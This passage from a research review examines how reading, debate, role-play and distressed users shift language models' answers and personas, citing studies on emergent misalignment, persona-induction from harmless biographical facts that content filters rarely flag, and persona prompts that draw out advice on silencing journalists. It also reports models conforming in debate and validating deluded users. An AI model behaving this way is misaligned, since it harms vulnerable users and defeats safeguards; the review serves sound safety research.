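To find out which parts of a text caused the shift, Geng and colleagues calculated how similar each sentence was in meaning to each survey topic. In one test they blanked out the sentences most relevant to the topic, and in another they gave the model only those sentences. They used six of the texts and ten topics, so each percentage for conservative or progressive texts comes from 30 answers.

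Grok changed 90.0% of its answers on these topics when given the full conservative texts, and the same share when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes mainly from the text's general outlook, not from specific information about the topic.

In the other half of the test, however, Grok saw only the most relevant sentences. With ten, it still changed 76.7% of its answers, and with fifty it was back to 90.0%. The relevant sentences were therefore nearly sufficient to change its answers, though not necessary. One possible explanation for both results is that almost any sample of a conservative book reveals that it is conservative, and Grok then answers in keeping with that outlook. This would not require long immersion, since ten sentences produced most of the effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, the other model in the test, changed only 16.7% of its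 answers with the full conservative texts, too few to say much about the cause.

This explanation may also account for the weak effect of web research. Research agents tend to quote short excerpts and write brief summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions. Their context therefore contains mostly descriptions of a conservative book, while the reading experiment fills the model's context with the conservative author's own words. The reading task then asks the model to summarize the text in its spirit, which adds the model's own words in support of the same view. Temkit's experiment shows that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

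The final question, which statement the model agrees with, is also ambiguous because it comes without an instruction to set the book aside. Grok might have been answering as a reader of Scruton, or even as Scruton. An exit probe could have distinguished these possibilities from a change in Grok's own answers.

### Changed answers without any reading

Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* posed each moral dilemma three times, and the share of dilemmas on which a model's verdicts were not all the same ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral questions after two weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and a model called Luna 85.6%. Ratings can be even less stable. *The Judgment-Consequence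 Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations the same healthcare questions ten times each, and they typically gave their most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question.

Random change of this size could account for several figures in the reading table. It is enough to explain GPT-5's 6% after progressive texts and 2% after research, and perhaps the figures of around 10% for the other models. Gemini's tool choices look especially noisy. They changed by 30% after conservative texts, 26% after progressive ones and 24% after research, although its stated beliefs changed much less.

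*The malleable mind* cites statistical tests as evidence that the shifts are not noise, but for individual models it tests whether the average proportion of changed answers is greater than zero. A proportion can't be negative, so a few random changes would make the average positive even if the reading had no effect. The tests should instead compare this proportion with the proportion that changes when the model reads nothing, or reads something neutral of the same length.

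The direction of the changes is better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, Grok's agreement shifted by an average of 37% after the conservative texts, which is too large and consistent a shift to be chance. After the progressive texts, the average shift was close to zero, even though 20% of its choices between two statements had changed. Those changes were either mostly random or went in both directions. There is therefore strong evidence that Grok moved to the right, but not that it moved to the left.

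### Questions on which models already disagree

The debate figures are far above this noise, but they depend on which questions Geng and colleagues chose. They had models write 600 dilemmas with no obviously correct answer, then selected 60 on which two models could argue from opposing positions. This favors questions on which models already disagree, and answers to those questions are probably the easiest to change. Temkit found that a one-sided history had about twice as much effect on questions where a model's answers already varied.

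How often a model changes its verdict in debate depends heavily on whether the count includes questions on which the debaters already agreed. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate 1,000 Reddit dilemmas, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them, whether or not the models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1. But in 66.1% of cases the two gave the same verdict at the start, and the debate ended at once. In the remaining 339 debates, Claude changed its verdict about 83% of the time. GPT-5's 54.7% should be compared with the 83%, and it would probably be much lower for a random sample of moral questions.

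GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of the same debates, in which both models answered at the same time without seeing each other's latest reply. When the models took turns instead, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to the verdicts given before its own, more so than Claude did. How firmly a model holds its position may therefore depend on the format of the conversation.

Models that changed their verdicts also tended to change their reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' lists grew by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. The models that gave way apparently changed more than their verdicts, although a model can also pick up its opponent's vocabulary without giving those values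 more weight.

### When a model should give way

A model that never changed its mind in a debate would be useless as an adviser, so a high rate of change is not a fault in itself. For factual claims, Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far a belief should move. If H is a claim and E is new evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Its odds should go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the belief should not change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* tested models that had not been trained as assistants, and found that larger and more capable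 ones followed this rule more closely.

When a question has a known answer, we can check whether a model improved by changing its answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it was shown a debate. The increase was barely statistically significant, and three other models showed no significant change. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) exposed nine older models to repeated misleading arguments about exam questions. Even the best of them, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases. A debate presents both sides, while a persuader presents only one. Geng and colleagues' persuasion and reading experiments resemble the one-sided case.

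Researchers can measure how many of the relevant facts remain in a discussion of a moral dilemma, even though the dilemma has no answer key. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracked the critical facts of ethics cases while groups of models debated them. At the start, the answers from a group of GPT-4.1 agents contained all of these facts. After three rounds, only 47% remained across the whole group, and an individual agent's answer contained 18%. A group that reaches agreement this way may base its verdict on fewer facts than its members had at the start.

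The political texts are a harder case, because policy views depend on values as well as evidence. But most of the texts are famous, and their arguments were almost certainly in the models' training data. Reading Burke again gives a model little new evidence, although it can bring in a good argument that the model's earlier answers didn't reflect. One test would be to have Grok read Burke and Marx together, in both orders, and then answer the survey questions. If the shift came from the merits of the arguments, the answers should be much the same in either order. If the answers followed whichever author came last, it would be hard to describe the shift as learning from either.

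## Playing a character: when the voice changes and when the values follow

After reading Scruton, Grok may have answered the political survey as Scruton, since the prompt didn't specify who should be speaking. In role-play, a user or developer specifies the speaker by asking the model to be someone else. A model's persona is the character it speaks as, including that character's goals, beliefs and traits. A model that speaks as Mara will write short, cold sentences, but it may or may not adopt her view that people who wrong you deserve ruin.

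### Context as evidence about who is speaking

A theory from Anthropic, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), predicts that a model's voice and values will often change together. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by all sorts of people. Knowing who someone is makes it easier to predict what they will write next, so, on this theory, the model learns to simulate a large cast of real people, fictional characters and robots. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and chatbot users are mostly talking to that character.

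In this theory, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which further training on something narrow and bad, such as computer code with security holes, makes a model express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in general, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear, because writing the code shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

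Text in the context can also make one speaker more probable than another. Researchers once got a rudimentary assistant out of a plain text predictor by showing it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful one. With s for a possible speaker, the theory amounts to

p(y | x, c) = Σₛ p(s | c) · p(y | x, c, s)

The first factor is how probable each speaker is given the context, and the second is how that speaker would answer the question. A revenge novel could raise approval of retaliation through the first factor alone, by making a vengeful speaker more probable, even if it contained no good argument for revenge.

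However, the school play example suggests the opposite. If the context makes it clear that the Assistant is helping to write a novel, then a cruel line is evidence about Mara but little evidence about the Assistant. The theory could therefore predict a large value shift after thirty chapters or none, depending on whether the model treats the text as a performance.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. They also consider that a human-like persona could be playing the Assistant, as an actor would. The view most relevant to long fiction is that the model simulates a whole story with the Assistant in it. In such a story, a helpful Assistant might become corrupted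 without intending to, as the hero of *Breaking Bad* does. This is speculation, and they think the evidence does little to decide between these views.

### A character assembled from harmless facts

The most direct test of context as evidence does not involve telling the model whom to play. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (February 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the context with questions and answers that gave biographical details about Adolf Hitler. Each detail was harmless, and none was enough to identify him by itself. They then asked the model five questions about who it was, such as what its name was and where it was born. In separate conversations, they asked five unrelated open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

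Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost every time after fifteen. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53.

The share of answers given as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Berczi and colleagues explain this as evidence adding up. By Bayes' theorem, each fact multiplies the odds that the speaker is Hitler and not the Assistant, and multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In the simplest version, after k facts,

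log [P(Hitler) / P(Assistant)] = a + b·k

where a is the starting value and b is the average strength of a fact. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact multiplies them by 3.2. The probability of Hitler is then about 3% after three facts, 50% after six and 97% after nine. The evidence builds up steadily, but the answers seem to change all at once. If a novel works in the same way, a user could see no change for many chapters and then a sudden one.

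A good fit to this curve is only weak support for the theory, since many processes start slowly and then level off. The same curve would also appear if the model needed several clues to work out whom the facts describe and then played that person without any change in its own values.

The fall to 53 also depends on the questions, which ask about wishes, opinions and dinner party guests and so leave a lot of room for a character to show. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment on the original questions fell only to between 70 and 80. The method also failed completely with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the facts have to point to a character the model already knows well from its training. The user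 invented Mara, so the model has no stored character of that name, although the betrayed partner who takes revenge is a familiar type.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. The models adopted the identity more than half the time after 3 to 10 facts. With harmless personas they adopted it fully and gave almost no misaligned answers, but with harmful ones they voiced the character's views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The harmless biographies have the same form as the harmful ones, so this comparison is a much better control than the dark-story experiment had. The misaligned answers therefore came from who the character was. Content filters flagged only 3% of these inputs, compared with 24% to 33% for a direct instruction to play the same character.

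In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found a related effect using examples that do show bad behaviour. With 16 narrow examples in the context, models from four families gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions 1% to 24% of the time. Telling the models to prioritise safety lowered the rate, while telling them to prioritise following the context raised it. A single sentence can apparently change how much weight a model gives to the examples, so the examples probably had not thoroughly replaced its values.

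A further test by Berczi and colleagues supports the same point more strongly. They mixed the Hitler facts with ordinary answers from an AI and put tags around the Hitler facts only. Llama answered as Hitler when the next question had tags, and stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the AI answers reversed the pattern. The model kept two characters separate within one context, and the formatting of the question determined which one it played.

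When a reader repeated the experiment, Llama's responses sometimes included a remark that the questions seemed to build up a profile of somebody. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that inducing a persona through examples in the context "is largely role-play".

### How Personascope separates voice from values

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of tests that scores how deeply a model takes on a persona separately from how much its behaviour changes. The model answers 30 items, each with a prompt and a marking scheme, and GPT-4.1 marks the answers.

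Persona-Adoption Depth is a score from 0 to 1 with five components: how often the model identifies as the character, how rarely it says it is an AI, how rarely it acknowledges playing a part, how well the identity survives pressure, and whether the character or the assistant role dominates. One of the pressure questions is an instruction for the model to step out of any character and say who it is as a language model.

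Value Drift also runs from 0 to 1 and has six components. Two measure how far refusals of harmful requests fall and how far the model engages with those requests in character. A third measures whether the model's limits erode over a nine-turn conversation. Two more score its answers to open questions about values and society. The last measures whether it stays in character to justify knowledge the character could not have. For example, the model writes a Python program as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and is then asked whether its knowledge of Python has limits. In one case, it insisted, as Voldemort, that it must have mastered Python on its travels.

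Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in four ways. Two used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. The last column describes one reply from each version to a question about how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| Method | Depth | Drift | Reply about journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
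| Fine-tuning, with tags that switch the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested restrictive laws and prosecutions |
| Fine-tuning without tags | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested finding compromising secrets |
| System prompt of two sentences | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested turning the public against them |

A model's name for itself is a poor guide to what it will do. The drift score has limits too, because the version with tags gave the leader advice but scored as low as the version that refused. One reply can't show how often that happens. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers instead, the depth scores changed by no more than 0.01, and the largest change in drift was from 0.64 to 0.58.

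The system prompt took very little effort to write, and it had more effect than fine-tuning. Much of this was due to its wording, which told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and to answer all later questions in character. Three rewordings with a similar instruction produced drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", depth was still 0.85 but drift fell to 0.18, so most of the drift depended on the instruction to answer in character. The bedtime stories raised the same problem, since they came with a line telling the agents that the story influenced their behaviour. GPT-4.1 may have given villainous answers because a developer had asked for them.

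Obedience could also explain why the prompted Voldemort wouldn't step out of character. The request to step out, an exit probe, contradicts the system prompt's instruction to answer everything in character, and models learn to follow system prompts. This exit probe also tests only who the model says it is. A model that says "I am Voldemort" might still give its usual answer if someone told it to drop the character and then asked whether blackmail is wrong.

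In one published conversation, the prompted Voldemort refused a request about dangerous chemicals at the third turn, then gave advice on suppressing the press at the ninth, after several exchanges in character. Berczi and colleagues present this as erosion, but the two requests differ, and several versions of Voldemort accepted the second without any earlier exchanges in character. Showing erosion would require the model to refuse a request early in a conversation and accept the same request later.

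### Claude, Marie Curie and Spiral

The same system prompt had very different effects on different models. Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. Claude identified itself as Voldemort 43% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4.1. It rarely refused the identity questions, but it kept more of its assistant persona when it answered them. The researchers think Anthropic's character and safety training probably explains the difference. That is plausible, but they could not compare Claude with a version that lacked this training.

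Anthropic says it wants a model that can change its voice and keep its principles, and Claude's result also doesn't quite show that. Claude hardly took on the voice, so we can't tell whether its principles would survive if it did. GPT-4.1 with only Voldemort's name in the prompt came closer, since it adopted the identity and drifted fairly little.

Marie Curie was the harmless control. Models adopted her persona deeply and their drift stayed near zero, so deep role-play alone doesn't make a model accept harmful requests. This agrees with the nine-persona study, but the result was almost guaranteed. The drift score measures movement towards harm, and a model that adopted all of Curie's values would still refuse to help make a dangerous gas.

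Spiral is a persona that a short, self-referential text can bring out in GPT-4o. On the measures used here, it changes almost only the model's tone. Its depth was 0.81, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests, once entirely in its own symbol-filled style, and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on the two sets of value questions.

However, five of the six drift components measure refusals and alignment scores, and a persona can distort judgment without changing any of them. The campus counsellor that advised a bullied student not to expect help broke no safety rule. A persona that flattered its users, or treated every institution as rotten, could still refuse all 40 requests. Personascope records some answers about flattery and dark personality traits, but leaves them out of the drift score. Spiral's near-zero drift therefore shows that it didn't become overtly harmful, but doesn't show whether it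 gave good advice.

Most of the scores also come from only eight samples per question, and leading questions inflated some early results. No configuration combined high drift with a shallow persona, which the researchers took to mean that the model's behaviour doesn't change unless it adopts an identity. But every configuration was an attempt to induce a persona. A dark novel could change the Assistant's advice while the model still called itself the Assistant, and these experiments would not have included that case.

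Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured moral judgments directly. They gave 15 models 100 persona descriptions and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a set of 30 questions that psychologists use to find out how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models gave each rating on a scale from 0 to 5 and repeated it ten times. Costa and colleagues then calculated

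R = 1 / (average standard deviation within a persona)

S = average standard deviation between personas

Robustness (R) is high if a model keeps giving the same ratings while playing one character. Susceptibility (S) is high if the ratings depend on which character it plays.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an R of about 108, so its repeated ratings typically varied by about 0.01 points, compared with about 0.3 points for the least stable models, such as Grok 4. S varied much less across models, from 0.66 to 1.04, and no family of models clearly stood out. Claude's answers were very consistent for a given character but still changed when the character did. A developer who tested only whether answers repeat could mistake that consistency for firm values.

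Costa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from the first stage of training, because it varied little between models from different developers. With 15 models, the lack of a significant difference between families is weak evidence for this. The shifts also don't show that any model's values changed, because the researchers asked for the character's ratings, not the model's own.

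### Whether a model treats the character's beliefs as true

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for a difference between acting and believing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used personas from history because it is fairly clear what such people believed and which of their beliefs were false. Charles Darwin's contemporaries wrongly thought that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but they knew that the Sun doesn't orbit the Earth. A model playing Darwin should therefore assert that the aether exists and deny that the Sun orbits the Earth.

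The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas, with 120 statements of each kind for every persona. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If the model came to treat the aether as real, the score for the statement about it should move towards 1. They also made the model assert a falsehood, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it kept asserting the falsehood. In another test they asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood.

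The table gives results for three kinds of further training. Open Character Training is an intensive method for instilling a character. The emergent misalignment row uses different statements, mostly about harmful subjects, and its probe figure is for statements that denied or excused historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by falsehood | Reasoned from falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
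| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Light training produced a model that spoke fluently as Darwin but hardly treated his false beliefs as true. Sturgeon and colleagues reached the same conclusion about system prompts and biographical facts in the context, the methods closest to a story. The two kinds of training that substantially changed the model's beliefs both altered its weights, which a conversation can't do.

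Role-play did have a small effect. Under every method, falsehoods that the character would have accepted were represented in the model's activity as somewhat less false than matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected. Neutral facts of the same length did not have this effect, and neither did a mixture of facts about other people. The persona therefore influenced how the model represented the statements, but not enough to make it represent them as true.

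In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the lightly trained Darwin asserts that the aether carries light. Told that many experts disagree, he stays in character but takes the claim back, saying that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The real Darwin was modest about physics, so a careful actor might write the same reply, and one retraction proves little. The averages are more convincing. The lightly trained models stood by the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have believed, which suggests that something other than the character's confidence determined which claims they defended.

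Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might be detecting how plausible a statement sounds. Its results also don't carry over easily to values. The model has abundant evidence about whether the aether exists, but no measurement shows that revenge is wrong. A model could keep its knowledge of physics while playing Darwin and still weigh mercy differently while playing Mara.

### Villains who hold back

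In a test by Yi and colleagues, models played villains less faithfully than moral paragons, even though the prompts told them they were expert actors. This suggests that playing a villain doesn't replace a model's values, since a model that had taken on the villain's values should play the part well. In a scene where two scheming rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best villain of the 18 models, wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. Skill at ordinary conversation didn't predict skill at playing villains. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth on a general chatbot leaderboard, and Claude Opus 4.1, near the top of that leaderboard, came sixteenth as a villain.

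The gap between paragons and villains is smaller than it sounds. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total deducted for lapses, M is the largest single deduction and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Each lapse costs between 1 and 5 points in D. The average difference of 0.59 is therefore worth roughly one extra minor lapse per character.

Yi and colleagues attribute the penalties to safety training, and the high penalties for traits such as deceit and selfishness give this explanation some support. But villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.39 for manipulative villains and 3.33 for cruel ones. Only 23 villains were loyal, but it would be odd for safety training to interfere more with loyalty than with cruelty. Villains who combine good and bad traits may be harder to write. A villain who shouts threats is also still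 nasty, so a clumsy portrayal doesn't show that the Assistant's kindness interfered.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, offer better evidence because they compared each choice with what the model would do without the persona. They froze 40 stories partway through and let six models play the characters from that point. At 3,846 decisions they replaced the persona with a bare record of the character's name, location and memories, and had the model choose again. They describe a choice as the product of two factors,

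π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) · w(a | h)

where a is an action, c is the persona and h is the story so far. The factor q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is how willing the model is to produce it whatever the persona.

The persona changed fewer than one choice in five. On three choices in four, the model without the persona already did something the character would have accepted. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious, and on one choice in six it held back where the character would have pressed on. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, and the most common ending was a standstill. Interviews during the story still found the characters' knowledge, relationships and traits intact, but a character's interview score didn't predict how far the persona changed its choices. Personascope found much the same gap between identity and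 conduct.

These figures probably understate the influence of the story. Zhang and colleagues sorted actions into five levels of forcefulness, from yielding to crossing a line by means such as force or deception, so switching between two quite different actions at the same level counted as no change. When they removed the persona, they also left the whole story in the context, including everything the character had already done, so the model's default choice was its choice after the story, not in a fresh conversation. The models' caution also had limits, since five of the six crossed a line about four times in five when the persona called for it.

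Some of the caution may come from the Assistant's traits affecting how the model plays the character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a request to help poison a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the model had shown no such preference before its later training. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect every voice the model produces, which would make Mara less ruthless than her author intended.

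Long role-play also doesn't seem to move a model further from its Assistant persona. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, for more than 100 exchanges. Over time the characters faded, and the models' personality scores moved back towards their scores without a persona. Models playing a character initially accepted more harmful requests than models without a persona, but refused more of these requests as the conversation went on. The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when users interviewed the character.

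That is encouraging, but the users in this experiment asked separate questions in a shuffled order. The character's description came at the start and grew more distant as the conversation continued. In a novel, each new chapter adds more of Mara's words and decisions, so a character that fades over a hundred unrelated questions might hold steady, or grow stronger, in a story about her.

### A changed speaker or a knowing performance

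When a persona comes from a prompt or from facts in the context, the evidence favours the view that the model is knowingly playing a part. Drift fell by more than two thirds when GPT-4.1's prompt no longer included an instruction to answer in character, and a pair of tags was enough to return Llama to its Assistant persona. If the models' values had changed, we would not expect their behaviour to depend so closely on these cues. By contrast, models with emergent misalignment defended falsehoods and reasoned from them without being asked to play a part. Models with intensive character training did so too, but their system prompts still included an instruction to play the character.

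Under the persona selection model, this contrast is less sharp, because the Assistant is itself a character rather than a neutral person playing one. "Acting" then means that the language model is simulating an Assistant who plays Mara, and "changed values" means that it is simulating Mara directly. Both can produce the same chapter. Their responses should differ when something happens that the Assistant would care about and Mara would not, for instance if the user stops mid-scene to say that the colleague is real and that the message to the colleague's clients is ready to send.

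A model can also do harm while playing a character. The advice about silencing journalists is equally useful whether the model is acting or sincere, and an agent that plays Mara while controlling an email account sends real email. Anthropic's rule that Claude must keep its core principles in any role therefore makes sense whichever reading is correct.

After a long novel, the most likely mistake seems to be that the model misjudges whether the story has ended. If a user writes "should I get back at him?" without saying that the story is over, the model has to guess whether the user or a character is asking, and whether to answer as itself or as Mara. If it answers as Mara, its values may still be unchanged, in which case it should return to its usual advice when clearly told to leave the story. None of these experiments tested this by asking a model a moral question after a long story and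 a clear instruction to leave it.

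## Conversations with distressed or probing users

A distressed user usually gives the model no character to play, so the model has no story to step out of. It may still stop behaving like its usual self, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call persona drift in *The Assistant Axis*. They looked for this drift in the internal activity of three models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

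### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues needed an activation direction for how closely a model keeps to its Assistant persona. Their method resembles the one for emotion directions, with roles in place of emotions:

1. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, with five system prompts for each. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. That makes 1,200 answers per role.
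2. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each answer was fully in character. A role needed at least ten such answers to count.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over all the text of those answers.
4. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average,

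v = μ(Assistant) − average of μ(role) over all roles

The projection of an activation h onto this axis, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how far h points in the Assistant's direction. A high projection means the model's activity resembles its activity as the Assistant.

Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, whether or not it is meaningful. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the main pattern of variation among the roles without using the Assistant's answers. In all three models, bards, ghosts and similar characters were at one end of this pattern, and reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. This pattern closely matched the Assistant Axis and was nearly identical in a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Later training thus seems to have placed the Assistant among helpful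 human characters that the model already represented.

The researchers confirmed by steering the models that the direction affects behaviour. Qwen normally gives its real name when asked for it while working as a debugger. When steered away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose regardless of the question.

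### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. For each area they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users, so that one model's habits could not determine the result. The three models under study received no system prompt.

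The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's usual range. Their projections fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users.

The researchers also grouped individual messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed.

| Messages followed by high projections | Messages followed by low projections |
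|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure on the model to reflect on its own processes |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what its experience is like |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

The average for writing conversations therefore hides a difference that matters for fiction. The model will probably stay near the Assistant persona when a user asks it to tighten a chapter of the revenge novel, and move away when a user asks it to speak as Mara or to make the prose rougher and more ironic.

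Some of this drift could be an appropriate change in tone, since a grieving user or a novelist needs a different voice than a programmer does. A lower projection therefore doesn't show that a model's values have changed.

### The latest message and the conversation behind it

There are two ways in which a model could end up far from the Assistant after a long, sad conversation. Each message could push it a little further from where it was, in which case the conversation slowly soaks in. Or its position could depend mainly on the message it is answering. With pₜ for the projection of reply t and mₜ for the user's message just before it, the simplest versions are

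pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + g(mₜ)  (soaking in)

pₜ = f(mₜ)  (latest message)

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used them to predict the projection of the model's next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If each message pushed the model a fixed distance, the message should predict this movement well, so the result is evidence against a gradual build-up over the conversation.

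The evidence is inconclusive. Replies may vary for many reasons unrelated to the user's message, and this variation could hide small, steady effects. A message's embedding also reflects whether the conversation is about software or grief, and the models' positions differ greatly between those subjects. Some of the 53% to 77% probably comes from that difference. A regression on only therapy conversations would be more informative.

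Lu and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A user who receives a warm, intimate reply may disclose more in the next message, and that disclosure then lowers the projection of the next reply. The conversation could then lead a model far from the Assistant even if the model responded only to the latest message. *AI Psychosis* (2026) supports the idea of such a loop, finding that delusion-related language escalated much less when the AI's replies took account of how delusional the user's language had become.

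Researchers can separate the effect of a message from that of the conversation before it by asking the same question after different contexts. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with real coding sessions in *ContextEcho*. They copied a session at several points, told the model to set the coding aside, and asked something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. After one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they sounded like an assistant. For example, a model that said it had no favourite language after the filler might choose Python after the session.

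The final question was identical, so the earlier context made the difference. The shift was present after one step of the session in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by the 25th in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 57 sessions tested on Claude Sonnet 5, it was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, so it did not build up slowly in any of the three models. An unrelated coding session had about the same effect as the original. The kind of text in the context therefore seems to matter more than the amount, which is similar to the plateau in the long-reading experiments.

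These results don't directly contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant, because Lu and colleagues measured replies about code, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Saying "I prefer Python" is also a change of manner rather than a moral failing. The measured shift depends heavily on the scorer. For the 57 sessions, the average change was a loss of 0.17 points with one scoring model and a gain of 0.12 with another. Newer models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

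In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one message a day. Because the script was fixed, the models' replies could not affect what the user said next. The imaginary user starts out stressed and worried about online tracking and gradually develops psychotic beliefs. Four trained psychology students rated how each reply interpreted the user's state.

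| Models | Day the model first treated the messages in clinical terms | Days on which it advised limiting or stopping use of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 7 and 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | 0 |

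Eleven of the 15 models eventually recognised a possible clinical problem, so a long conversation with a deluded user doesn't always make a model less careful. The other four became more emotionally supportive as the user deteriorated, which is closer to the drift that Lu and colleagues describe. Recognising the problem was not enough to protect the user, since the GPT-5.1 models did so but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

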